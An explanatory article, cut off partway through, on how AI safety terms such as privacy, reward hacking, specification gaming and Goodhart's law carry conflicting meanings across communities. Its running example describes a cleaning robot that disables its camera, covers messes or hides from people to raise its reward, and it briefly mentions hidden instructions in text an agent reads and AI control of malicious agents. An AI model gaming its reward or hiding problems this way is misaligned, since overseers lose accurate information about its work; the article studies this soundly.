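# Conflicting uses of AI safety terms: privacy, reward hacking, specification gaming, Goodhart's law and mesa-optimisation

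## Who uses these terms, and two ways they go wrong

Research on AI safety, which aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, has drawn people from computer science, philosophy, engineering, law and the social sciences, who brought their own terms with them. Five terms cause particular confusion. Privacy has separate technical, legal and social meanings. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people optimise it or use it for control. Specification gaming means satisfying the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and many authors treat it as a synonym of reward hacking. Reward hacking can mean either exploiting a flawed reward during training or cheating on a task described in a prompt. Mesa-optimisation occurs when training produces a model that itself searches for options that score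 well on an objective it represents internally.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, report that researchers also disagree about which topics belong to AI safety. They argue that the field includes any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, and they note that many people in the field speak as if it dealt only with catastrophes that future systems might cause.

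### The communities

Reinforcement learning theorists study systems that learn by trial and error from a numerical score. They prove theorems, so their terms need mathematical definitions.

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the subject to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger that machines smarter than humans could pose to human survival. The paper credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) with turning those worries into a technical programme. Many alignment researchers publish on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where a term can catch on before any peer reviewer has asked for a definition.

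Evaluators of language models build tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Some do red-teaming, in which they act as an ill-intentioned user. Evaluators outside the company that built a model usually see its behaviour but not the reward used to train it, and this affects which definitions they find usable. Privacy and security engineers write down an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, then ask whether a system can withstand that attacker. Lawyers take a word's meaning from a statute, a contract or a court, because that meaning determines each party's obligations.

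AI ethics researchers study how deployed systems affect people, especially those the systems treat unfairly. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), the field gained momentum once deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm, and it settled around principles such as fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy.

Researchers classify privacy differently. Bo and colleagues list it as a principle of AI ethics. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues said they supported work on privacy but set it aside because their subject was accidents. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count it as AI safety research that the field has wrongly treated as marginal.

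### Reward, policy, proxy and target

Amodei and colleagues illustrated their problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which can also illustrate the basic terms. Suppose its designers give it one point for each minute in which its camera shows no mess, and only for those minutes. This scoring rule is the reward function. The robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action; teaching material from Vanderbilt University (2019) defines a policy as a mapping from perceived states of the environment to actions. A policy can be as simple as a lookup table, or it can involve a long computation such as a search. The idea of mesa-optimisation starts from the second possibility. Training adjusts the policy over many attempts to increase the reward. Deployment is the period in which the robot cleans customers' offices.

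The office manager's target is a clean office. The reward function counts minutes without visible mess, and that count is the proxy, the quantity that training optimises. The robot might earn 50 points an hour by cleaning properly, because messes keep coming into view. If it disables its camera, it earns 60, but the floor stays dirty. Training that selects for reward will favour disabling the camera if it finds that policy. Amodei and colleagues described this case and two others, in which the robot covers messes with opaque material or hides when people are around so that they cannot tell it about new ones.

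Now suppose that the reward function is sound and the robot has learned to clean offices well, but someone sends it to a factory. Strategies that were safe in an office may be dangerous there. Researchers call this difference between training and deployment conditions distribution shift. Unlike the disabled camera, which comes from a bad objective, the factory accident can happen under a good one. Amodei and colleagues sorted safety problems by where the process went wrong. The designer may have written the wrong objective, may have a right one that is impractical to check often, or may have a right one and still get bad behaviour because the training data or the model was inadequate. Many disputes over terms are about which of these categories an incident belongs in.

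In the Vanderbilt University material, the reward signal defines the goal of the learning problem. Taken literally, that makes the robot with the disabled camera a success, since it found the policy with the highest reward, but an alignment researcher would call it a failure. The formal problem doesn't include the manager's wishes until a theorist adds a second function to represent them, which formal work calls the "true reward".

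The same terms apply to language models with small changes. The policy turns the text a model receives into the text it produces. The proxy may be a reward computed from human ratings, a set of tests that the model's code has to pass, or a benchmark score. The target is what the developers hoped the proxy would measure.

### Jingle and jangle

Terms can go wrong in two ways that psychologists have already named. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) traces the names to Edward Thorndike and Truman Kelley. Thorndike defined the jingle fallacy in 1904 as using the same name for two or more distinct phenomena. Kelley defined the jangle fallacy in 1927 as using different names for the same phenomenon, and his example was "intelligence" and "achievement".

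Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, give examples from personality questionnaires. In a case of jingle, two scales are both labelled "orderliness", but one contains the statement "I do unexpected things" and the other "I can never find anything". The first may be measuring spontaneity. The statement "I finish whatever I begin" is used to measure both "grit" and "conscientiousness", which is jangle.

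Conflicting terms do harm only when readers take a finding about one thing for a finding about another (jingle), or treat two findings about the same thing as unrelated (jangle). Jangle is easier to catch, at least in psychology. The article *Beyond redundancy* observes that researchers there have concentrated on it because standard statistical tools can show that two scales overlap, and have paid less attention to shared labels that hide real differences. Hanfstingl and colleagues suggest looking for both faults by comparing studies' results. Conflicting outcomes from studies with the same specifications hint at jingle, and suspiciously similar outcomes from studies with different specifications hint at jangle. They propose this as a direction for research, and no working detector of this kind exists yet.

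Jingle, the use of one word for different things, is common in AI. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is an agenda drawn up with more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. It calls for a standard taxonomy and lists three widely used words that each have two meanings.

| Term | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AI security | Protecting AI systems from cyber threats | The implications of advanced AI for national security |
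| Alignment | Alignment with a specific user | Alignment with broader societal values |
| Control | The general problem of steering AI systems | A specific set of guardrails for artificial general intelligence |

The meaning of "AI security" has also changed over time. Gekker and colleagues recall that early work under that name dealt mostly with inputs that fool image classifiers and with attackers who tamper with training data. Their own definition is much broader and includes protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and using AI in cyber defence. They do not count how often each meaning occurs, so the list reflects practitioners' experience and does not measure how common the confusion is.

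The same agenda provides an example of jangle. It defines AI security to include using information security techniques to contain and control AI agents that may be malicious, while Roytburg and Miller describe "AI control" as constraining harmful behaviours. Writing software to limit which files an agent may open is therefore AI security under the first definition and AI control under the second, and a funder who searches for one term may miss work filed under the other. The overlap is only partial, since guarding model weights against a human thief is security work that nobody would call AI control.

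Better labels will not settle every case. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers treat alignment as keeping a system to a given objective, often as a verifiable formal property, while ethics researchers ask whose values and interests the objective represents. Using separate words would prevent some misreadings, but the two groups would still disagree about which question deserves funding.

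*Rigor in AI* (2025) lists "value alignment" among the constructs with competing definitions, along with "hallucination" and "AGI". It also objects that technical terms can mislead by keeping their everyday meanings. In ordinary English, for example, hallucinating requires the ability to perceive. "Hacking" and "gaming" have a similar drawback because both suggest intent, and the cleaning robot can end up with a disabled camera without any intent.

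### How far apart two of the groups are

One explanation for jingle and jangle is that people in neighbouring fields do not talk to each other. *What are we really measuring?* names disciplinary fragmentation as one of several causes in psychology. Some evidence now exists on how much researchers in AI safety talk to those in AI ethics.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings, since 2018, of the two main conferences on AI ethics. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engages with the other field's positions and one for how far it joins the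 concerns of both fields in a single framework. They classed papers that scored below 3 on both as "disengagement", which covers 95.4% of the papers with a full text. The other 163 set the two fields' concerns side by side, work on a joint problem, or attack the other field. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

The authors checked the model's scores on 272 papers and report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

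κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Their first scores gave 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own score if the reasons persuaded them, which raised the values to 0.68 and 0.62. The later values are respectable, but the earlier pair is the better guide to how two independent readers would compare, because the judges had not yet seen the model's argument.

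The model may also have marked too many papers as disengaged. The check covered all 172 papers that the model had first put in a rarer class, but only 100 of the roughly 3,360 it had marked as disengaged. A sample of 100 could easily miss an error rate of two or three per cent, which would add about 70 to 100 papers to the 163. Even then, more than nine in ten papers would still be disengaged.

The meaning of "disengaged" is less clear than the number. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh introduce disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, but their scores measure only whether a paper addresses them. Someone writing about the internal circuits of a language model may have no reason to discuss fairness, yet their paper is put in the same class as one whose author avoided the subject on purpose. The study therefore contains a small jingle of its own, because it uses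 "disengaged" for both.

The scores also don't measure misunderstanding. Two researchers who never cite each other may use a word in the same sense, and an author who discusses the other field at length may still misread it. The study leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the safety vocabulary developed, and it has no separate category for lawyers, security engineers or evaluators.

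Roytburg and Miller reached a similar result by studying co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of the links between co-authors join people from the same camp. However, they assigned papers to camps by counting safety and ethics keywords, so they built a difference in vocabulary into the analysis. Bo and colleagues, who surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, found that technical researchers collaborate across disciplines less often than the others. They recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the communities together, so the field as a whole may well be more divided than their sample.

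The separation between the fields does not affect all five terms equally. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list mesa-optimisation among the concerns found mostly in AI safety papers, along with outside tampering with an agent's reward signal. Their list is based on word counts and on one author's sorting of titles and abstracts, which nobody checked independently, but it is plausible for such a specialised term. If ethics researchers rarely use the term, the disputes over its meaning must be within AI safety. Privacy, by contrast, is studied in both fields, which work on some of the same techniques, such as differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change an algorithm's output.

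## Privacy: four meanings that can disagree about one system

People who call a language model "privacy-preserving" may mean any of four things. Statisticians and privacy engineers often mean that it meets the mathematical limit set by differential privacy. Researchers who attack models to see what leaks out tend to mean that it does not reproduce its training data. Scholars of technology and society often mean that it respects contextual integrity, under which information goes only where the norms of its setting allow. Lawyers in the European Union mean that it complies with data protection law. A system can have some of these properties and lack the others.

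### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of an algorithm that takes in a database and produces a result, such as an average or a trained model. Benthall and Cummings (2024), in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, give the standard definition, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. Take any two databases X and X′ that differ in one entry, and any set S of possible results. The algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

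Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from random noise that the algorithm adds. Epsilon (ε) is at least 0, delta (δ) is at least 0 and less than 1, and smaller values of either give stronger protection.

Suppose X contains the medical record of a patient, Maria, and X′ has a blank entry in its place. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, e^ε is about 2.72, so a result that has a 1% chance of appearing without Maria's record has at most about a 2.7% chance with it. The inequality also holds with the databases swapped, so the chance with her record is at least about 0.37%. Anyone who sees the result learns little about what Maria's record contained. A positive δ allows a small extra probability, which developers usually keep to something like one in a million.

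The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. Early theorists suggested values such as 0.1 or 0.01, while practitioners now prefer values from 1 to 8. At ε = 8 the factor is about 2,981, and the result that had a 1% chance without Maria's record could have up to a 99.97% chance with it. Benthall and Cummings recall a backlash against Apple when people suspected it of using ε = 42. Two companies can therefore both truthfully claim differential privacy while offering very different protection.

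How much noise an algorithm needs depends on how much one person's data can change the result. If a hospital publishes the average age of 1,000 patients, all between 0 and 100, one patient can shift the average by at most 0.1 years, and noise of roughly that size is enough for ε = 1. To train a model this way, developers limit how far any one example can move the model's weights and add noise to each update. The noise makes the model less accurate.

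People can still learn things about Maria from a differentially private study. If the study finds that nearly everyone who takes a certain drug has epilepsy, a colleague who knows that she takes it can guess her diagnosis. The finding would have been the same without her record, so the study can satisfy the definition with a very small ε.

### Absence of memorisation

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) defines memorisation as a model's tendency to store and reproduce specific training examples or rare sequences, and distinguishes it from inference. For example, a model that reproduces Maria's address from a training document has memorised it, while one that guesses her city from her spelling is making an inference.

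Researchers test for memorisation by attacking the model. In an extraction attack, they prompt it until it produces training text. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes one that recovered a person's full name, address and phone number from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tests whether a record they already have was in the training data by comparing the model's confidence on it with its confidence on records the model has never seen. Membership can itself be sensitive, since being in a hospital's training data implies that someone was a patient. The US standards body NIST lists privacy attacks of this kind in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

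Developers can prove that training is differentially private, but they can't prove that a model has memorised nothing, only that their tests found no memorisation. Brown and colleagues warn that attacks improve, so a model that resists today's attacks may still leak data under later ones. A model trained with differential privacy can also still recite a passage that appears in thousands of entries, because differential privacy limits only the effect of any one entry.

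Memorisation is more serious at some stages of training than at others. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have overstated the danger from pre-training, the first and largest stage, because the model processes most of the pre-training text only a few times. They worry more about fine-tuning, which repeats a smaller set of often more personal text, and they cite work in which fine-tuning raised memorisation rates from 0–5% to 60–75%.

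The word "memory" is also ambiguous. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what training has left in a model's weights from a chatbot's memory feature, which saves notes about a user and inserts them into later conversations. A user can open and delete the notes, but nobody can look up and delete one fact in the weights. Tests for memorisation examine only the weights.

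### Contextual integrity

Neither of these properties depends on who receives the information, but older ideas of privacy do. *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It* (Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2026) puts several of them in order before translating them into formal logic. In 1890 Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis defended a "right to be let alone", which for information means that nobody else has access. Alan Westin later described privacy as people's claim to decide who learns what about them, so access becomes acceptable with permission. Helen Nissenbaum objected that people give permission for a particular setting. Someone who states their HIV status on a dating app has not agreed that recruiters and insurers may use it. Markovich and colleagues cite a 6.2 million euro fine against the dating app Grindr in 2021 for a violation of this kind.

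Nissenbaum set out her theory of contextual integrity in 2004. It equates privacy with appropriate flows of information, and the norms of each social setting determine which flows are appropriate. A norm has five parameters:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information may flow

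In an example from Benthall and Cummings, a family doctor (sender) may pass a patient's (subject) medical record (type) to a specialist (recipient) when the patient asks for a referral (transmission principle). Changing one parameter, such as replacing the specialist with the patient's landlord, can make the flow wrong. Sharing too little information can also violate the norms. If patients could not tell their doctors about their health, that would be a privacy failure under contextual integrity, but not under any definition of privacy as secrecy.

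### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, including public information such as a person's phone number on a website. It calls handling such data "processing", which covers collection, storage, use and disclosure. Anyone who processes personal data needs a lawful basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest. Purpose limitation also requires them to collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and restricts later uses incompatible with those purposes.

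Lawyers have not settled how these rules apply to memorised data. KC and colleagues describe two views. On one, memorisation is part of processing and needs a lawful basis even if nobody extracts the data. On the other, memorised data resembles stored data that nobody has accessed, and the developer's main duty is to prevent access. They take a position in between, in which memorisation needs legal justification and the harm grows as the information becomes accessible outside its original setting. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in 2024 that whether a model counts as anonymous depends partly on how likely someone is to obtain personal data from it. Extraction tests can therefore serve as legal evidence, but passing one does not settle whether the developer collected the data lawfully.

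### One medical assistant and one staff directory

Suppose a hospital uses differential privacy, at ε = 1, to train a medical assistant on patient records. Months later, a doctor enters Maria's epilepsy diagnosis into the assistant. Maria's employer asks for confirmation of her sick leave, and the assistant replies with a note that names the diagnosis.

Differential privacy still holds. The guarantee covers only the training records' effect on the weights, and the assistant got the diagnosis after training, from the text it was working with, so a smaller ε would have made no difference. The assistant also didn't reproduce training data, because it copied the diagnosis from the doctor's entry.

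The note clearly violates contextual integrity. The type of information is a diagnosis, the recipient is an employer, and Maria had not agreed to the transfer, which breaks the principle of medical confidentiality. The hospital has probably broken the GDPR as well. The regulation protects health data, such as a diagnosis, more strictly than most personal data, and sending it to an employer is a further act of processing that needs its own justification. The hospital collected the diagnosis to treat Maria, and telling her employer is hard to reconcile with that purpose.

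For the opposite pattern, suppose the hospital trains a second model on its public staff directory, without adding noise. A patient asks how to reach a doctor, and the model recites the doctor's name and office number word for word, which is memorisation of personal data. The model also fails any useful standard of differential privacy. If it gives the right number 99% of the time with the doctor's entry in the training data, and one time in a million without it, then with δ = 0, ε must be at least ln(0.99 / 0.000001), or about 13.8. Yet giving the number to a patient who needs it fits the norms of a hospital directory. The number is still personal data, but the hospital collected it so that patients could call, and it can probably show a lawful basis for using it.

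| Meaning of privacy | Assistant names a diagnosis to an employer | Model recites a doctor's office number |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | No failure | Failure |
| Absence of memorisation | No failure | Failure |
| Contextual integrity | Failure | No failure |
| Data protection law | Probably a failure | Probably no failure |

An evaluator who ran only extraction attacks would pass the assistant and fail the directory. Most people would want the reverse.

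### What technical researchers study under the name of privacy

Technical researchers have worked mostly on the properties that the medical assistant satisfies. Mireshghallah and Li analysed 1,322 papers on privacy in AI, published between 2016 and 2025 at eight leading conferences (three on security, three on machine learning and two on language processing). They started from 2016 because a widely used method for training neural networks with differential privacy appeared that year.

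GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, selected papers that used modern methods such as deep learning and studied privacy problems in AI systems, rather than using AI to solve general security problems. To check the selection, the authors labelled 50 papers by hand from each of the three groups of conferences. Their labels matched the model's for every paper from the security and language conferences and for 96% of those from the machine learning conferences. GPT-4.1 then sorted the selected papers by the kind of incident each could help to identify or prevent. The authors refined its instructions on small samples and agreed with 96% of its answers on a final sample of 50.

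| Kind of incident | Examples of research in the category | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| A model reproduces training data | Extraction and membership attacks, training with differential privacy | 48.4% |
| Chats leak through the provider | Computing on encrypted data, training or running models on users' own devices | 43.6% |
| A model infers personal attributes | Working out a location from a photo, profiling users | 5.8% |
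| An agent or its context leaks data | Contextual integrity, hidden instructions in text that an agent reads | 2.0% |
| A model gathers scattered public facts | Extracting personal information from public sources | 0.2% |

The two largest categories make up 92% of the 1,322 papers. Contextual integrity shares the 2.0% category with several other topics, so at most about 26 papers are in that category because of it. The three smallest categories together make up 4.4% of papers at the machine learning conferences, 13.4% at the security conferences and 20% at the language conferences.

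The final check is weak evidence for the small categories. A sample of 50 papers would contain about four from all three combined and about one on agents. An error rate of 4% is large compared with their combined share of 8%. But even if the true share were 12%, the imbalance would still be very large.

The design of the categories matters more than the errors. A method that trains a model without collecting everyone's data in one place counts as protection against leaked chats, even if its inventors tested it on images and never thought about chatbots. The 43.6% therefore measures work on techniques that could protect chats, though much of that work may have had other aims. The eight conferences also leave out places where lawyers and social scientists publish, such as FAccT, the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency where Brown and colleagues presented their paper.

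Mireshghallah and Li go further and call the distribution a misallocation of effort. They cite incidents that did not involve memorisation. Security researchers found an open database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with more than a million lines of logs that included chat histories. More than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok became publicly searchable after users pressed a button to share them. These incidents prove that the neglected harms are real, but an argument about allocation also needs to compare them with the harm from memorisation, and nobody has measured one against the other.

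### Why differential privacy fits text badly

Even for training data, differential privacy needs a clear definition of an entry, such as one patient's row in a hospital database. Brown and colleagues argue that text has no such unit, because people write about each other and one secret can appear in many places. Suppose Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob tells Charlie in another conversation. If a developer deletes all of Alice's messages, Bob's reply to her still mentions the divorce. Deleting the whole conversation between Alice and Bob still leaves the one between Bob and Charlie.

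The inequality shows how much this weakens the protection. Suppose that each message is an entry, ε is 1 and δ is 0, and ten messages mention the divorce. Comparing a database that contains all ten with one that contains none requires applying the inequality ten times, which raises the factor from 2.72 to e^10, or about 22,000. The developer can still truthfully report ε = 1, but the guarantee for Alice's secret is ε = 10.

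Developers can choose a larger unit and treat everything one user wrote as a single entry. Mireshghallah and Li mention research at Google that does this for fine-tuning. Alice's entry then includes all her own messages, but Bob's remarks about her are part of his entry.

Brown and colleagues also reject the usual alternative, sanitisation, in which developers remove names, numbers and other private details before training. Sanitisation works for secrets with a fixed format, such as credit card numbers, but misses those expressed in ordinary prose. They propose a stricter standard, that a user's data should never appear or be inferable outside the context in which the user expected it. Since no existing method achieves this, they conclude that developers should train only on text that people wrote for the public. This excludes some of the text on the open web, because people also post things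 to expose others, or write for a few acquaintances on a page that anyone can read.

The argument is conceptual and has no experiment, but its main point follows from the definition. Differential privacy is still useful for some text, such as a password that occurs in only one message, which gets the full guarantee. The proposed remedy covers only training data, so a model trained entirely on public text could still send Maria's diagnosis to her employer.

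Text that users type into a chatbot raises similar problems. In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 papers on protecting such prompts from the company that runs the model. More than three quarters of the papers proposed one framework for every use, and more than half did not discuss how their method could fail. All 11 publicly available tools they examined offered general protection for chatbot use, and none relied on differential privacy. Ganesh and colleagues argue that no single tool can suit everyone. An employee who works on confidential reports needs strong protection, while someone polishing casual emails cares more about speed.

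Their paper also shows how easily the meanings can be confused. It notes that differential privacy is a mathematical concept and contextual integrity a social theory, and that neither is a technique for protecting prompts. It then uses both names for families of techniques, to keep the text readable. The paper states this in a note, but a reader who skips it could think that contextual integrity is a kind of software.

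### Joining the mathematics to the norms

Benthall and Cummings think that differential privacy and contextual integrity can make up for each other's weaknesses. The mathematics of differential privacy doesn't determine which ε suits a hospital or a census. Contextual integrity offers a way to judge whether a flow of information is appropriate, but no algorithm for making it appropriate. It is also framed around one piece of information about one person, which fits a medical record better than a model trained on thousands of records.

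They add a sixth parameter, the transmission property, which describes what an algorithm does to the information on its way, such as "with Gaussian noise of mean 0 and variance 1". This differs from a transmission principle, such as "with the subject's consent", which states a condition that ought to hold. A norm could then allow a hospital to send researchers statistics about its patients' diagnoses, for public health purposes, with ε no greater than 1. They also apply the scheme to the US census, where it distinguishes differential privacy from swapping, another method of protecting the data.

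The sixth parameter makes it possible to state such a norm, but experts will have to choose ε and defend their choice until society forms settled expectations about differential privacy. Benthall and Cummings acknowledge that it has not yet done so, partly because many people do not understand the technique. The scheme gives a clearer answer about Maria, because her diagnosis reached her employer exactly as the doctor entered it, and the noise in the training process belongs to a different flow.

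### Harm from steps that are each lawful

Contextual integrity and data protection law agreed about both hospital systems, but they can also disagree. KC and colleagues describe a cancer survivor whose national law entitles them not to declare a past diagnosis to insurers. The survivor has switched on a chatbot's memory feature and tells the chatbot about their fear that the cancer will return. Later they ask it for help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot draws on its notes to draft the answers. The word "cancer" appears nowhere in them, but they do bring up routine check-ups at a hospital and time away from work for health reasons. The survivor submits the form, and the insurer's software rates them as a higher risk.

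KC and colleagues call this compositional privacy harm and define it by three conditions. Each step is lawful on its own, removing or changing any step would have prevented the harm, and the whole chain carries information out of its original setting, against that setting's norms, with a real effect on the person. A reviewer of the chatbot would find a secure memory that the user had chosen to switch on, and a reviewer of the insurer would find software that had assessed the answers on the form. The definition excludes a single company that combines data from its own services, because European courts already deal with that case.

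The first condition is the most doubtful. A lawyer could argue that the chatbot broke purpose limitation when it used a conversation about fear to fill in an insurance form. KC and colleagues reply that the company's declared purpose, "personalised assistance", covers both uses, and that the GDPR does not tie purposes to the setting in which someone shared the information. If a court read purposes more narrowly, the example would be an ordinary breach. The insurer may also have broken the law that protects survivors, depending on whether that law covers indirect signs of a diagnosis. The case is hypothetical, and KC and colleagues leave open how often such chains cause serious harm in practice.

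Differential privacy and tests for memorisation would detect no problem here, because the information never entered a training set. They would also detect no problem when a model collects facts that were already public. Mireshghallah and Li show a research tool finding the name of someone's cat in a comment buried in a web page. Websites use such details in security questions, so a seemingly trivial answer could help a thief take over an account.

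### One definition or a family of problems

Legal scholars have long argued about whether all the problems people call privacy have something in common. *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (Solove, 2006) classifies these problems instead of looking for a common core. It lists sixteen, in four groups: collecting information, processing it, spreading it, and invading people's lives. Solove drew on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that the things we call games share no single feature but have overlapping similarities, as members of a family do. He included problems that had gained significant social recognition, especially in law.

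Angel and Calo (2024), in *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, object to that test because it counts a harm as a privacy problem when the right courts, officials and scholars talk about it as one, but gives no principle for deciding whose voices count. They observe that a talk on biased advertising would fit in at a privacy conference while a talk on a faked news screenshot would not, and that nobody can say why. They also think a broad concept hides conflicts. Checking an algorithm for discrimination may require more personal data, while protecting privacy may require less, and calling both concerns "privacy" makes the choice between them harder to see.

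They propose their own definition, under which a privacy problem must involve an observation that exposes people to an unbalanced information relationship and leaves them vulnerable or powerless.

Solove (2026) replies in *Against Privacy Essentialism* that this definition is vague, because nearly every relationship is unbalanced to some degree, and that it does not explain what an observation is. He also thinks it leaves out obvious cases. If someone posts an ex-spouse's secrets online, the two may have known just as much about each other, so their relationship may have been balanced. Another difficulty he mentions is whether a machine can observe. If it cannot, the insurance software that marks down a cancer survivor may fall outside the definition.

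Solove's main argument is that courts have denied people protection because they understood privacy too narrowly. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), one of his examples, the US Supreme Court refused to let some people sue a credit agency that had wrongly marked them as possible terrorists, because the agency had not yet sent their files to anyone. Solove says he knows of no case in which too broad a concept led to less protection, and that Angel and Calo provide none. This is a good reason for courts to keep the concept broad, but it does not answer the complaint about hidden conflicts. Solove responds to that complaint by saying that people have to weigh competing values whatever they call them.

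The dispute is about which harms the law should recognise, and AI researchers can report results without resolving it. Solove accepts that the general word "privacy" can lead people to confuse different problems, and that they sometimes need a more specific one. Another researcher can check the claim "differentially private at ε = 1 for each patient record", and a hospital would not take it to mean that the assistant can keep a diagnosis from an employer.

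## Goodhart's law: from a remark on monetary policy to four mechanisms

"Goodhart's law" began as one economist's remark, whereas "privacy" acquired its meanings in separate professions. Other writers reworded the remark, and researchers have since attached further claims to the new wording.

### The remark and the slogan

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The remark was an aside in a paper about monetary policy, according to the blog post *Goodhart's Law, or duck-shoving* (2025), which cites the economists Chrystal and Mizen.

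Suppose a central bank notices that spending rises and falls with bank lending, so it caps bank lending to restrain spending. Firms then borrow from lenders outside the cap and spend as much as before, and the two figures no longer move together. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that such a regularity can be genuine. It depends on the institutions that existed when economists collected the data, and the cap has changed how those institutions behave.

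Most people quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Most authors credit this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *'Improving ratings'* (1997) examined the spread of audits in British universities. These audits dealt less with students' education than with what institutions provided for it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with rewording the law in 1996 and Strathern with making his version popular. In this slogan, "target" means the proxy, the number that people try to raise. The slogan doesn't mention the underlying goal, such as the clean office that the office manager wanted from the cleaning robot.

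Goodhart's remark is about the relationship between two quantities, while the slogan is about the quality of one measure. In the lending example, the relationship breaks down, but the lending figure still counts bank loans accurately. The blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* gives a clearer example of the difference. Goodhart advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which introduced modern inflation targeting. If the slogan held without exception, the consumer price index would have stopped being a good measure of inflation once the central bank had to meet a target for it. Goodhart's remark implies only that the regularities the bank relies on to control inflation may fail.

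Neither sentence implies that anything gets worse except a relationship or a measure. Machine-learning researchers often use the name for a third claim, that optimising a proxy too hard leads to worse results on the goal it stands for. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) calls this an extreme form of the law. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) defines an "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", the hypothesis that pursuing almost any stated goal to the extreme would kill everyone, but takes no position on whether it is true. Accepting Goodhart's remark is no reason to accept this hypothesis, even though they share a name.

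### Four mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) tried to reduce the ambiguity by sorting cases by cause. They define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their simplest model, a decision-maker sets a threshold and accepts only options whose proxy score exceeds it. They identify four mechanisms and acknowledge that these do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

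**Regressional.** Whoever selects for a high score also selects for luck. Suppose the proxy is the target plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula:

expected target = average target + (score − average score) × Var(target) / (Var(target) + Var(noise))

If the target and the noise both have mean 0 and variance 1, an item that scores 4 has an expected target value of 4 × 1/2 = 2, and the other 2 points are expected noise. About one item in 430 scores 4 or more, so a developer who keeps the best of several hundred versions of a model might well end up with one. A version that scores exactly 4 has only about a 0.2% chance of having a target value of at least 4.

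In this case, the test was fair, the models did nothing unusual, and the developer read the scores honestly. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) calls the part of the gain that comes from noise "pure gaming", which suggests that someone cheated, when the cause is only selection on a noisy score. Selection also helped the developer, since the chosen version's expected value of 2 is far above the average of 0. A version scoring 6 would have an expected value of 3, so the shortfall would grow from 2 to 3, but the expected value would also be higher.

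In **extremal** Goodhart, selection pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. One cause is a proxy that was too simple from the start. Gao and colleagues describe a model that learns to rate answers from examples in which longer answers are always better, and so keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. The other cause is a real change in the system or the instrument. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit, which changes the relationship between measured wind speed and damage at the top of the scale.

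In the **causal** mechanism, the decision-maker's own action breaks the relationship between the measure and the goal. Someone who uses a map of wind speeds to site windmills may build so many that they slow the wind, even if the map was correct and the builder understood it perfectly. In another of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a teacher who wants students to learn more just changes their grades.

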